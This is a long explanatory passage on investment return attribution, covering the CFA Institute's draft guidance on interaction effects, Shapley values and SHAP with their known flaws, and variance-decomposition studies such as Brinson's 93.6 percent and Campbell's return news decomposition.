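CFA Institute's draft, open for comment from October 14 to December 12, 2025, covers marketing materials, though the institute notes that many of the practices also suit reports to existing clients. The draft recommends that firms either combine the interaction with selection or show it separately. It advises against ignoring the interaction, assigning it at random, dividing it proportionally among segments or splitting it equally between selection and allocation. It gives the same reason as Campisi, that managers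 commonly allocate first and select second. It also mentions managers who pick shares from the bottom up and make no primary allocation decision.

The formal recommendation is only that a firm that combines the interaction with another effect should disclose which one. Bailey (2025), in *Guide to Best Practices of Return Attribution Reporting Exposure Draft Comments*, noticed the mismatch between this neutral rule and the text that favors selection. She asked the institute to remove the bias and to list any cases in which combining the interaction with allocation would be appropriate. Capital Group (2025), a large fund manager, wanted to be allowed to assign the interaction to a decision based on whether the manager had over- or underweighted the sector, which is similar to Spaulding's approach. Spaulding objected to the description of interaction as an "unintended cross-product" but "heartily"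 agreed with the two permitted treatments, including the one ranked last in his firm's essay.

The draft itself mixes up the two versions of selection. Kniep (2025), in *Comments on Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting*, pointed out that the draft's selection formula counts the interaction twice, because it uses the fund's weights while the interaction is also shown separately. The worked example uses the benchmark's weights and correctly reaches a selection effect of 3.2 points. But the line that adds up the sectors reads 4.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 3.2. The terms on the left come from the fund's weights and add up to 3.3, while the total comes from the benchmark's weights.

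The draft also mislabels the symbols in its interaction formula, so a reader who followed it literally would calculate allocation a second time. Anyone who used the printed selection formula but calculated the interaction correctly would get effects that add up to 2.0 points, when the excess return is 1.9. Adding up the amounts exposes the mistake here, but not in the currency example from Flaig and Junike.

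The draft treats residuals similarly. Their causes include trades that the calculation omits, errors and the linking of several periods. If the two-sector fund repeats its year exactly, it gains 21 percent over two years and the benchmark gains 14.49. The excess is 6.51 points, but the two yearly attributions add up to only 6. Firms often use a smoothing algorithm to spread the remaining 0.51 over allocation and selection. CFA Institute asks firms that don't show a residual separately to disclose which effect contains it.

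Bailey wanted firms to correct errors before smoothing, so that the algorithm could not hide them. Kniep, whose firm William Blair shows attribution for periods as long as sixteen years, warned that the effect of smoothing often grows with the length of the period and makes the results less meaningful. In its *Exposure Draft Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025), the Canadian Investment Performance Council asked firms to document their smoothing method and apply it consistently.

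The most common objection concerned currencies. CFA Institute wanted firms to present only effects that reflect the investment strategy, and to show a currency effect only if the manager makes currency decisions. Kniep, Spaulding and the Canadian council disagreed. Spaulding's example is an American investor who owns shares in BMW. The shares' dollar value depends on both their price in euros and the exchange rate. If the report has no currency effect, the currency's contribution is counted as selection.

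This objection points to a weakness in the premise that attribution should follow decisions. A falling dollar changes a fund's return whether or not anybody took a view on it. Leaving currency out because nobody made a decision about it makes the selection figure less faithful to the calculation, and credits or blames the stock picker for the exchange rate. Capital Group raised a related difficulty: because it picks shares from the bottom up, one could argue that an allocation effect does not reflect its strategy at all. If the two-sector fund worked that way and dropped the allocation effect, it would have to report all 3 points as selection.

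The final version, CFA Institute's *Guide for Return Attribution Reporting* (2026), dropped "Best Practices" from its title. The guide's web page is dated November 23, while *Work in Process*, CFA Institute's list of projects, gives October 2026 as the release date for a document with the same comment period. According to the list, that document is not authoritative guidance for the Global Investment Performance Standards, the industry's main rules for presenting returns. The objections above were to the draft, so a firm should use the wording in the final guide.

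### What a selection figure has to disclose

Selection in the two-sector fund can be 1, 2 or 3 points without any arithmetic mistake. The word has no definite meaning in a written explanation unless the explanation specifies whether the calculation used the benchmark's sector weights or the fund's. If it used the fund's, Spaulding's preferred label, "selection plus interaction", is more accurate than "selection".

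The explanation also has to identify the benchmark and the sectors, because the selection effect measures stock picking within whatever sectors the analyst defined. Bailey warned that changing how segments are defined can significantly affect the results. Suppose half of the benchmark's technology holding was in chipmakers, which returned 14 percent, and half in software, which returned 6 percent. The fund owned only chipmakers, and they also returned 14 percent. If technology is one sector, the fund's selection effect is +1 point at the benchmark's weights. If chipmakers and software are separate sectors, the manager picked no better than the benchmark in technology and worse in utilities. Selection is then −0.6 points, allocation is 3.4 and the interaction is 0.2, so the manager no longer appears to have picked stocks well, even though the holdings and the excess return are the same.

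Several smaller disclosures matter when they apply: whether the excess return is arithmetic or geometric, and whether selection includes currency movements or part of a residual. Capital Group asked where such disclosures should go, since it already provides them when a client opens an account. In a written explanation they belong next to the figure, because people copy sentences out of reports without the appendix.

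A writer who justifies the choice by the manager's process needs evidence of that process. A language model that has only the attribution table cannot tell from the weights and returns whether the manager chose sectors first, shares first or both at once. It can still write a sentence with a definite meaning: "Against a benchmark of 40 percent technology and 60 percent utilities, selection added 2 points at the fund's own sector weights, including 1 point of interaction."

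## What Shapley averaging settles and what it leaves to choice

An obvious compromise in the disputes over the order of drivers and over which driver gets the interaction is to calculate every order and average the results. In the revenue example, price gets the average of 200 and 260, or 230, and quantity gets the average of 360 and 300, or 330. In the two-sector fund, allocation and selection get 1.5 points each. These averages are *Shapley values*, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

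### The formula and its axioms

To use the formula, an analyst has to know what every possible subgroup would have earned. In an attribution, the members are the drivers, and v(S) is the change from the baseline when only the drivers in the set S have moved to their final values. With n drivers in total, driver i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of drivers in it. The right-hand bracket is what driver i adds once the drivers in S have moved. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those drivers come before i. For price in the revenue example, S is either empty or contains only quantity. Each case has weight ½, so the formula gives ½ × 200 + ½ × 260.

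Shapley averaging is the only rule that satisfies all four of these axioms. The amounts add up to the total (efficiency). Two drivers that would always add equal amounts get equal shares (symmetry). A driver that never changes the result gets nothing (dummy). If an outcome is the sum of two others, such as total revenue from two products, each driver's amount for the whole is the sum of its amounts for the parts (additivity).

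In the revenue example, the axioms allow only one answer. Of the 560, 200 comes from the price change alone, 300 comes from the quantity change alone, and 60 arises only when both change. Additivity lets the analyst divide these three pieces separately. Quantity is a dummy for the 200, so all of it goes to price. Price is a dummy for the 300, so all of it goes to quantity. Price and quantity are symmetric in the 60, so each gets 30.

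One-at-a-time attribution fails efficiency because it leaves a residual of 60, and sequential updating fails symmetry because it gives the whole 60 to one driver. But symmetry is hard to reconcile with Campisi's view that the sector decision comes first. For two drivers, Shapley averaging also produces the equal split that CFA Institute's 2025 draft advised against. So averaging settles the order only for people who agree that no driver should come first.

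### The case for Shapley in portfolio attribution

In *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) argue that investment firms should adopt the method. They treat an investment process as a set of features that a firm can switch on or off, such as a return forecast or a risk limit. A backtest, which simulates the process on past data, estimates performance for each combination of features.

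They want an attribution to leave no residual, to start from the true benchmark result, and to give the same amounts however the features are numbered. They also want it to be monotonic, meaning that a feature's amount should not fall if its contribution rises or stays the same in every combination. They cite a 1985 proof by H. P. Young that only the Shapley value meets all these demands.

In Moehle and colleagues' first example, from a textbook by Carl Bacon, the choice of method makes little difference. A portfolio returned 8.3 percent and its benchmark 6.4 percent. The return would have been 5.2 percent with only the manager's country weights, and 9.4 percent with only the manager's choice of shares. One-at-a-time attribution gives −1.2 points to countries and 3.0 to shares, leaving 0.1 points of the 1.9-point difference unattributed. The Shapley values are −1.15 for countries and 3.05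 for shares. Their paper also describes the differences between methods as not very significant here.

The choice of method matters much more in the second example, a simulated strategy with seven features: five return forecasts, a rule that accounts for taxes, and a limit on risk. Risk means how far the portfolio's returns are likely to stray from those of the S&P 500. It was 0.1 percent with every feature off and 2.0 percent with all of them on. Measuring the effect of each feature alone and adding these effects to the baseline gives 14.7 percent, because any forecast used alone, without the limit, drives the portfolio far from the index. The risk limit gets no credit under this method, since a portfolio that tracks the index has hardly any risk to limit.

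*Leave-one-out* attribution, which removes one feature at a time from the full process, errs in the opposite direction. With the limit in place, removing one forecast does not lower the risk, because the other four use up the allowance. The method therefore attributes no risk to any of the forecasts, and the total comes to −1.0 percent.

The Shapley values add up to exactly 2.0, but Shapley values always add up to the total being divided, whatever the data. A better argument for them is that they average each feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The tax rule, for instance, increased trading when it was the only active feature and reduced it when many others were active. Its negative Shapley value for trading is a reasonable summary, but it doesn't show that the direction of the effect depends on the other features.

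The exact calculation needs 2ⁿ backtests for n features, which is 128 for seven, 1,024 for ten and about a billion for thirty. For longer lists of features, Moehle and colleagues recommend estimating the average from a random sample. An analyst can sample whole orders of adding features, which always gives amounts that sum to the total, or sample single steps, where one feature joins a random set of others. In their test with ten features, sampling single steps was more accurate for the same number of simulations, but the amounts need rescaling to match the total. They warn that no attribution can be more accurate than the simulator behind it.

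### The list of drivers

Shapley averaging removes the dependence on order, but the analyst still decides what counts as a driver. Suppose that in the revenue example, 100 customers bought one unit each last year and 65 customers bought two each this year. The quantities are still 100 and 130, and the prices are still 10 and 12.

| Driver | Two drivers | Three drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 230 | 241.7 |
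| Quantity | 330 | – |
| Customers | – | −583.3 |
| Units per customer | – | 901.7 |

Price is now credited with 11.7 more, though the price increase is the same. With two drivers, the increase of 2 applies to either 100 or 130 units. With three, some orders apply it to 200 units, as if all 100 old customers had bought two each, and others to 65 units, as if the remaining customers had bought only one each. Neither situation occurred, but both enter the average. Price's contribution also varies more across orders, ranging from 130 to 400 instead of from 200 to 260.

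The company can avoid this by keeping customers and units per customer next to each other in every ordering, which brings the amount attributed to price back to 230. But this assumes that quantity is one driver with two parts. A sales director who manages customer numbers and units per customer separately might well disagree.

Listing the same driver twice also changes the result. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) showed this for statistical models. Suppose units sold and units shipped are always equal, and the analyst lists both as drivers. If the calculation treats knowing one as knowing both, price gets 240 and each copy of quantity gets 160. Together the copies get 320, instead of the 330 that quantity gets when listed once, and each looks less important than price.

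Kumar and colleagues worry about how this affects audits for discrimination. If another input perfectly matches a sensitive one, such as ethnicity, including both can lower the sensitive input's score without changing the model's decisions. One proposed remedy, *asymmetric* Shapley values, uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, so a duplicate that is merely an effect scores zero. Kumar and colleagues reply that the scores then depend heavily on what the analyst knows about causes.

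### The baseline and the path

A different baseline can change the attribution. Suppose the company had budgeted for a price of 12 and sales of 120 units. Its revenue of 1,560 is then 120 above the budget of 1,440, and price contributes nothing to the difference because it was exactly as planned. It is correct to say both that price added 230 relative to last year and that it added nothing relative to the budget.

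For models, the baseline can also depend on what the explanation is for. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with a baseline person of the same age. Age then gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. This is useful for someone who wants a loan next year, but it would be a bad way to check for age discrimination, because this baseline gives age a score of zero however much the model relies on it.

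The scores also depend on the scale of the outcome. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching the model's output between a probability, the logarithm of the odds and a yes-or-no decision can change the sign of an input's score and which input ranks as most important.

Shapley averaging also does not account for what happened between the baseline and the result. In the earlier example, where the price rose in January and sales grew from March, price was credited with 200, but Shapley averaging would still give it 230. Evans (2014), in *More Techniques for Better Attributions*, argues that the theoretically correct attribution follows the drivers' actual path. He tested monthly methods on ten successive six-month options on the S&P 500, judging them against a daily attribution. Averaging the orders was about as accurate as *Aumann-Shapley*,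 a related method that moves all drivers together in a straight line. Both did badly in a month when the option's sensitivities moved far outside their starting and ending values.

Evans concluded that shorter time steps mattered more than a finer calculation between the endpoints, though the bond study showed that short steps also have limits. The averaging method and the straight-line method can also disagree. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of cubing the sum of two numbers, the first rising from 0 to 5 and the second from 0 to 1, so that the result rises from 0 to 216. Averaging over the orders attributes 170 of this to the first number and 46 to the second, while the straight-line method attributes 180 and 36.

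### Leaving out a correlated driver

*SHAP values*, the scores in many fund managers' feature-importance charts, come from applying Shapley's formula to a single prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced them in 2017. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the model's average prediction. If a credit model gives an applicant 640 points and the average applicant 700, the SHAP values divide the 60-point difference among income, debts and other features.

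The Shapley formula requires a prediction for every subset of the inputs. An analyst explaining a change in revenue can leave price at last year's value. A credit model can't run without a value for income, so the usual way to leave income out is to average the model's predictions over many possible incomes. One common method, called *conditional*, takes those incomes from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs still in use. Another, called *interventional*, takes them from all applicants, whether or not they fit the applicant's other inputs. The two methods agree if the inputs are independent, but inputs in lending and finance rarely are.

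*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example of the difference between the conditional and interventional methods. A model has two inputs, A and B, which are 0 or 1 and always equal. The model outputs A and ignores B. The average output is 0.5, so when both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional method attributes 0.25 of this difference to each input, because knowing B reveals A, while the interventional method attributes all 0.5 to A.

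The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but the conditional method gave nonzero scores to the other seven. A reader could easily conclude that the model relied on a measurement it never used. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to fill in missing inputs from a single chosen baseline, and they prove a separate uniqueness theorem for that method.

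Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional method on causal grounds. Inside the computer, the inputs cause the output however they are related in the outside world, so an analyst can study what an input does by setting it to any value. They note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but approximated them interventionally to save computation. They think the interventional version should have been the definition.

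This is a good argument if the explanation is meant to be faithful to the model's computation. But the interventional method has a serious weakness, which Kumar and colleagues illustrate with a model whose third input is the product of the other two. Drawing the inputs separately creates impossible cases, like a company with a price of 12, sales of 130 units and revenue of 1,000. Such cases never appeared in the model's training data, but its outputs for them affect the scores. Other researchers have exploited this by building a model that discriminates when given real applicants but not when given artificial ones, so its explanations look fair.

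The conditional method can also be used legitimately to detect proxies. A lender's model may ignore ethnicity but use a postcode that reveals it, and a conditional score for ethnicity could expose this. The score describes what ethnicity reveals about the output, so a writer should not present ethnicity as something the model used. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third approach, using knowledge of how the inputs affect one another to separate an input's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other inputs.

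Researchers have not settled on one replacement method. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists random, conditional and interventional replacements as three common options. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the alternative aside.

Uniqueness theorems do not determine which rule to use for missing inputs. Lundberg and Lee claimed that SHAP values were unique even without assuming symmetry, but Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this by showing that attributions computed from a single fixed order of the inputs satisfy the remaining conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a restricted form of symmetry added back. That theorem also takes the rule for missing inputs as given, so it establishes one answer for each rule, and the analyst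 must still choose the rule.

### What a score does not reveal about the model

Increasing an input that has a positive SHAP value can lower the prediction, although people often read such a value as advice to increase the input. Kumar and colleagues show this with a model that has one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². The input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the input's Shapley value is +2. But 2 is the model's highest possible prediction, so any change to x would lower the prediction.

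Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to SHAP and any other method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, and when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input must be scored by its own function. For models as flexible as neural networks, someone who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the prediction. The scores depend partly on how the model behaves at a distant baseline, so two models can have identical scores for an applicant even though a slightly higher income would raise one model's prediction and lower the other's.

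This worst-case result does not apply to linear models, and a particular SHAP chart may well point in the right direction. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The best defense of SHAP is that it explains something else, which is how this prediction came to differ from the baseline. An applicant who wants to know whether earning more would help should ask for the model to be run again with a higher income, the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

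Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity axiom, which they think suits only additive models. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that both average zero, the inputs always get equal scores. If their values are 1 and 100, for example, each gets 50. The equal split is defensible, though it seems odd for such different numbers, because replacing either input with its average would reduce the output to zero. Moehle and colleagues likewise think features that help only in combination should share the credit. The scores would mislead only a reader who took them to mean the output is equally sensitive to both inputs.

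A harsher criticism came from a series of papers in 2023. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input which is irrelevant to a prediction can get a higher score than a relevant one, and that a relevant input can get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

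| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that both inputs are 1 and that all four rows are equally likely. Setting A to 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever B is, so A alone decides the prediction. But A's score is zero and B's is 0.25. The average output is 0.75. Learning A first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1. Learning B first raises it to 1.25, and learning A then lowers it by 0.25, so A's two contributions cancel.

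B's score is calculated correctly and describes how B shifts the average, but it poorly explains why the output was 1. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) had concluded that the whole approach was fundamentally flawed. By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues attributed the problem to defining v(S) as an average prediction, not to Shapley's formula, and proposed new scores based on logic. If v(S) is 1 when a set of inputs guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, A scores 1 and B scores 0. These scores identify the deciding input, but they no longer divide the gap of 0.25 between the prediction and the average, so they measure something different from the original SHAP values.

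### One score, several channels

Even a well-chosen Shapley value is a single number, but an input can affect an outcome in several ways at once. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) studies this problem in trading models, using the Sharpe ratio as the outcome. This ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of its returns. A trading signal can improve the ratio by raising returns or reducing volatility. It can also lower the ratio by causing so much trading, or *turnover*, that the costs exceed the gains. A Shapley value for the ratio after costs combines these effects.

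Liang and colleagues instead trace each signal through the calculation. They estimate how a small increase in exposure to a signal would change the portfolio's holdings, then how those changes would affect turnover, returns, volatility and finally the Sharpe ratio. A signal's contribution to the average return after costs is its contribution to the average return before costs, minus the cost rate times its contribution to turnover.

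They applied the method to 346 large US stocks from 2006 to 2024, with 18 signals and trading costs of 0.05 percent. In a neural network, 13 signals improved the Sharpe ratio before costs, but only 6 did after costs. Two signals based on a stock's latest and predicted unexplained returns helped before costs but were the most harmful after costs, because they caused so much trading. Someone who saw only their negative scores might have concluded that these signals were useless at finding profitable trades.

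The amounts are local slopes, so they need not equal the Shapley values or add up to the Sharpe ratio. Their correlation with separately estimated Shapley values was about 0.90 for the neural network and 0.76 for a model built from decision trees. The individual estimates are also noisy. Between 7 and 10 percent of the yearly contributions were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance.

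The method also starts by using SHAP values to estimate how the holdings respond to small changes in the signals, which is risky for a neural network given the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. Acting on the results provides better evidence. Without retraining the network, Liang and colleagues increased its exposure to signals that had helped after costs in earlier data and reduced its exposure to the others. In later trading periods, the version that accumulated these adjustments over time raised the Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.58 to 0.83, and average daily turnover fell from 26.7 to 13.0 percent. This supports the explanation that excessive trading had hurt the network's performance, but it does not confirm the amount assigned to each signal.

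## What it means to explain a share of variance

The revenue growth of 560 is a single outcome, but analysts often want to explain many outcomes together, such as a fund's returns in 120 months. They usually do this by dividing up the variance of those returns, and write sentences like "asset allocation explains 90 percent of the variation". This is a different claim from saying that asset allocation produced 90 percent of the return, which may well be false.

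Suppose a company receives a fixed rent of 90 a month and also owns a shop whose profit averages 10 a month but varies. The rent provides 90 percent of the company's average income but explains none of the variation in income, because it never changes. The shop's profit explains all of it.

The usual measure of explained variation is *R²*. It comes from a regression, which fits a line to predict the outcome from one or more drivers. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the prediction errors to the variance of the outcome. With a single driver, it equals the square of the correlation between the driver and the outcome.

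### Two shops on one street

Now suppose the company has two shops, A and B, and wants to explain the variation in their combined monthly profit, Y = A + B. Each shop's profit has a variance of 4. The shops compete for the same customers, so one tends to do badly when the other does well. Their *covariance*, the average product of their deviations from their means, is −2. The variance of the total is

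Var(Y) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 × Cov(A, B) = 4 + 4 − 4 = 4

How much of this variance does each shop explain?

| Method | Shop A | Shop B | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop's own variance | 100% | 100% | −100% |
| Regression, A entered first | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Regression, B entered first | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Covariance with the total | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Shapley average of the two regressions | 50% | 50% | 0% |

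In the first row, each shop's variance equals the total's variance, and the covariance term of −4 cancels the excess. It is therefore correct to say of either shop that its variance equals 100 percent of the total's.

The regression rows apply sequential updating to variance. The covariance of A with the total is 4 − 2 = 2, so their correlation is 0.5 and A alone has an R² of 25 percent. Adding B raises R² to 100 percent, because A and B sum to the total, and B gets the other 75 percent. The second driver gets more because the shops tend to move in opposite directions, so either one alone predicts the total poorly. With a covariance of +2, the first driver would get 75 percent and the second 25 percent.

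A *covariance share* is a driver's covariance with the total divided by the variance of the total, which is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 percent, for each shop. This assigns each shop its own variance plus half of the covariance term. Shapley averaging of the regressions also gives 50 percent, but the two methods agree only because the shops are alike. If A had a variance of 9, B a variance of 1, and their covariance were −1.5, the covariance shares would be 107 and −7 percent, while the Shapley shares would be 93 and 7 percent.

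Shop B's share is −7 percent because its profit tends to be high when the total is low, which steadies the company's income a little. A manager who read that B "explains 7 percent of the variation" would not guess this, and one who read that it "explains −7 percent" would probably suspect a typing error.

### The 93.6 percent

*Determinants of Portfolio Performance* (Brinson, Hood and Beebower, 1986) is the source of the most famous share of variance in finance and of one of the two versions of the Brinson formulas. It covers 91 large US corporate pension plans over the forty quarters from 1974 to 1983. A plan's *policy* is its long-term mix of shares, bonds and cash. Target weights were not available, so the study used each plan's average holdings over the decade to measure this mix. The policy return is what the plan would have earned by holding that mix in market indexes.

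For each plan, Brinson and colleagues regressed the actual quarterly returns on the policy returns. The 91 R² values ranged from 75.5 to 98.6 percent and averaged 93.6 percent, so a typical plan's returns rose and fell closely with those of its policy mix.

The 93.6 percent is policy's share of the variance in returns, not its share of the return itself. The average policy return was 10.11 percent a year and the average actual return was 9.01 percent, so policy alone would have earned 112 percent of what the plans got. Market timing, the choice of securities and other effects lowered the plans' return by 1.1 percentage points a year.

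Policy also explained almost none of the differences between plans in these data, so the 93.6 percent figure doesn't apply to them. Large companies tended to choose similar mixes, so policy returns had a standard deviation across plans of only 0.22 percentage points a year. The standard deviation was 1.43 for actual returns and 1.45 for the gap between actual and policy returns. If plans with better policies had generally earned more, the gap would have varied less than actual returns did. The three figures imply a correlation close to zero between policy returns and actual returns across plans.

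The misreading comes partly from *Determinants of Portfolio Performance* itself. The paper wrote precisely about "variation" when it reported the 93.6 percent, but it also concluded that policy decisions dominate a plan's total return. The abstract of the follow-up study, *Determinants of Portfolio Performance II* (Brinson, Singer and Beebower, 1991), calls policy the "overwhelmingly dominant contributor to total return". The finance professor Roger Ibbotson later called the idea that policy explains more than 90 percent of performance "folklore", in an editorial quoted in *Roger Ibbotson attacks asset allocation "folklore"* (2010).

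### Ninety, forty or a hundred

Ibbotson and Paul Kaplan had already tried to settle the matter in *Does Asset Allocation Policy Explain 40, 90, or 100 Percent of Performance?* (2000) by separating the possible meanings of the claim and measuring each one. They used ten years of monthly returns for 94 US balanced mutual funds, which hold both shares and bonds, and five years of quarterly returns for 58 pension funds.

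| What policy explains | Mutual funds | Pension funds |
|---|---|---|
| A fund's variation over time, median fund | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| A fund's variation over time, average | 81.4% | 88.0% |
| Differences in return among funds | 40% | 35% |
| Level of return, average | 104% | 99% |

The last row is a ratio of returns, not a share of variance. It is near 100 percent because the average fund did about as well as its policy mix. For the mutual funds, it is slightly above 100 percent because active management and its costs reduced the average return.

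The first and third rows can differ even more than they do here. If every fund held the same mix of index funds, policy would explain 100 percent of each fund's variation over time, but there would be no differences among funds to explain. If the funds held different mixes of index funds, policy would also explain all of the differences among them.

The high figures for variation over time also come mostly from being invested in the markets at all, rather than from a fund's particular policy. When Ibbotson and Kaplan replaced each mutual fund's own policy with the S&P 500, the average R² was still 75.2 percent. With the average policy of all the funds, it was 78.8 percent, only 2.6 points below the figure for the funds' own policies.

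Like the 90 percent figure, the 40 percent figure can vary. It depends on how actively the managers in the sample traded. Ibbotson and Kaplan showed this by blending each fund's returns with its policy returns, while keeping the policies the same. Policy would have explained 81 percent of the differences among the funds if they had been half as active, and 14 percent if they had been one and a half times as active.

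### Taking out the market

In *The Equal Importance of Asset Allocation and Active Management*, Xiong, Ibbotson and colleagues (2010) repeated the analysis with a much larger sample of 4,641 US equity funds, 587 balanced funds and 400 international funds, from May 1999 to April 2009. They split each fund's return into the market return (the average return of similar funds), the policy return beyond the market, and the return from active management. They then subtracted the market return and repeated the calculation.

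| Average share of variation over time | US equity | Balanced | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total return** | | | |
| Market | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| Policy beyond the market | 18% | 20% | 19% |
| Active management | 15% | 10% | 26% |
| "Interaction effect" | −16% | −18% | −19% |
| **Return beyond the market** | | | |
| Policy beyond the market | 48% | 36% | 49% |
| Active management | 41% | 39% | 45% |
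| "Interaction effect" | 11% | 25% | 6% |

Each share is the R² from a separate regression on one driver, so the shares need not add up to 100 percent. For US equity funds' total returns, they add up to 116 percent, and Xiong and colleagues call the −16 percent that brings the total back to 100 an "interaction effect". This differs from the 60 of revenue that existed only because price and quantity both rose. A fund's return is the sum of its three parts, so no part of it depends on two of them changing together. The interaction effect appears because the drivers' movements overlap or offset each other. The same method would give the two shops 25 percent each and an "interaction" of 50 percent.

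Xiong and colleagues conclude that policy and active management are equally important in explaining why similar funds earn different returns. That is a fair summary of their shares, which are 48 and 41 percent in one case and 36 and 39 percent for balanced funds, though the balancing term of 25 percent for balanced funds is large enough to matter. They add that the result depends heavily on the funds, the peer group and the period.

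Xiong and colleagues compared US equity funds with one another in each of 120 months. Policy explained from 0 to 90 percent of the differences between funds, depending on the month, with an average of 40 percent.

Such swings need not mean that policy predicts returns better in some periods than in others. An earlier study by Raman Vardharaj and Frank Fabozzi had found that policy explained 72 percent of the differences among funds in 2000–2004 but only 15 percent in 1995–2004. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt the calculation with similar funds:

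| Percentage points a year | 2000–2004 | 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fund returns | 8.39 | 3.13 |
| Spread of prediction errors | 4.44 | 2.88 |
| R² | 72% | 15% |

R² was higher in 2000–2004, even though the typical error had grown from 2.88 to 4.44 points. Policy explained a greater share of the variance because the funds' returns were much further apart, which made the denominator bigger. An analyst who saw only the two percentages would probably conclude, wrongly, that policy had become a better guide to a fund's return.

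### News about dividends and news about returns

Everyone in the pension fund dispute could observe the driver. Explaining why the whole stock market moves is harder, because the drivers are changes in expectations, which economists can't observe directly.

A share is worth its expected future dividends, discounted to the present. An unexpected rise in its price must therefore come from higher expected dividends or from a lower *discount rate*, the return that investors require. Campbell (1991), in *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns*, used this to divide the variance of market returns. The equation, which is a close approximation, is

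unexpected return = cash-flow news − discount-rate news

Cash-flow news is the change in expected future dividends, and discount-rate news is the change in expected future returns. The minus sign is there because, if dividends stay the same, a share can earn more in future only by starting from a lower price today. The variance is then

Var(unexpected return) = Var(cash-flow news) + Var(discount-rate news) − 2 × Cov(cash-flow news, discount-rate news)

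In monthly US data for 1927–88, Campbell found that each of the three terms contributed about a third. These estimates give four different figures for the share of the market's variation that news about dividends explains. The variance of that news is a third of the total. Its covariance share, which includes half of the last term, is a half. In a regression, it would explain 75 percent if entered first and 25 percent if entered second.

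*Pitfalls in VAR based return decompositions* (Engsted, Pedersen and Tanggaard, 2010) describes the same difficulty in later research. The covariance term makes the shares hard to interpret, so some economists remove it with a statistical procedure that handles the drivers one after another. The result then depends on the order. It is unclear whether dividends or returns should come first, and published studies have used different orders.

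### The part nobody estimated

Expectations can't be observed directly, so Campbell estimated them with a *vector autoregression*, or VAR. This is a set of regressions that use the current values of the return and its predictors to forecast their values next period. One common predictor is the ratio of dividends to prices. When new figures arrive, the model's forecasts of all future returns change, and the discounted sum of these changes is the discount-rate news. Cash-flow news is what remains of the unexpected return.

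Suppose the market unexpectedly falls by 10 percent. If the model attributes 6 points of the fall to higher expected returns, the other 4 count as cash-flow news, meaning bad news about dividends. A model without a useful predictor might attribute only 2 points to higher expected returns, leaving 8 as cash-flow news. If the predictors could not forecast returns at all, the entire fall would count as cash-flow news, even if nobody's expectations about dividends had changed.

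Chen and Zhao (2009), in *Return Decomposition*, objected to the method because returns are very hard to predict. Estimates of discount-rate news therefore contain large errors, which carry over into cash-flow news because it is the residual. They tested the method on US Treasury bonds, which should have no cash-flow news because their payments are fixed in advance. According to Engsted and colleagues, they found that the variance of cash-flow news was at least as large as that of discount-rate news.

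The test that produced this damaging result was faulty. Chen and Zhao used returns in excess of a short-term interest rate, and Engsted and colleagues show that the residual then contains news about future interest rates, which varies. In *Growth or Glamour?*, Campbell, Polk and Vuolteenaho (2009) add that a bond portfolio whose manager keeps buying and selling doesn't have the fixed payments of a single bond.

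The objection was more damaging to research on stocks. In 2004, Campbell and Vuolteenaho had reported that *value stocks*, which are cheap relative to the company's book value, respond more strongly to market-wide cash-flow news than expensive *growth stocks* do. This could explain why value stocks have earned higher returns, since losses from lower dividends are permanent while losses from higher discount rates are partly recovered later. Chen and Zhao reversed the finding just by replacing one predictor, a price-earnings ratio based on average earnings over ten years, with a ratio based on the latest year's earnings.

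### What the replies settled

Campbell and colleagues confirmed these reversals but rejected the diagnosis. In their view, the results depend on the choice of predictors, not on which kind of news is the residual. Returns, dividend growth and the dividend-price ratio are linked by an equation, so a model that forecasts two of them also implies a forecast of the third.

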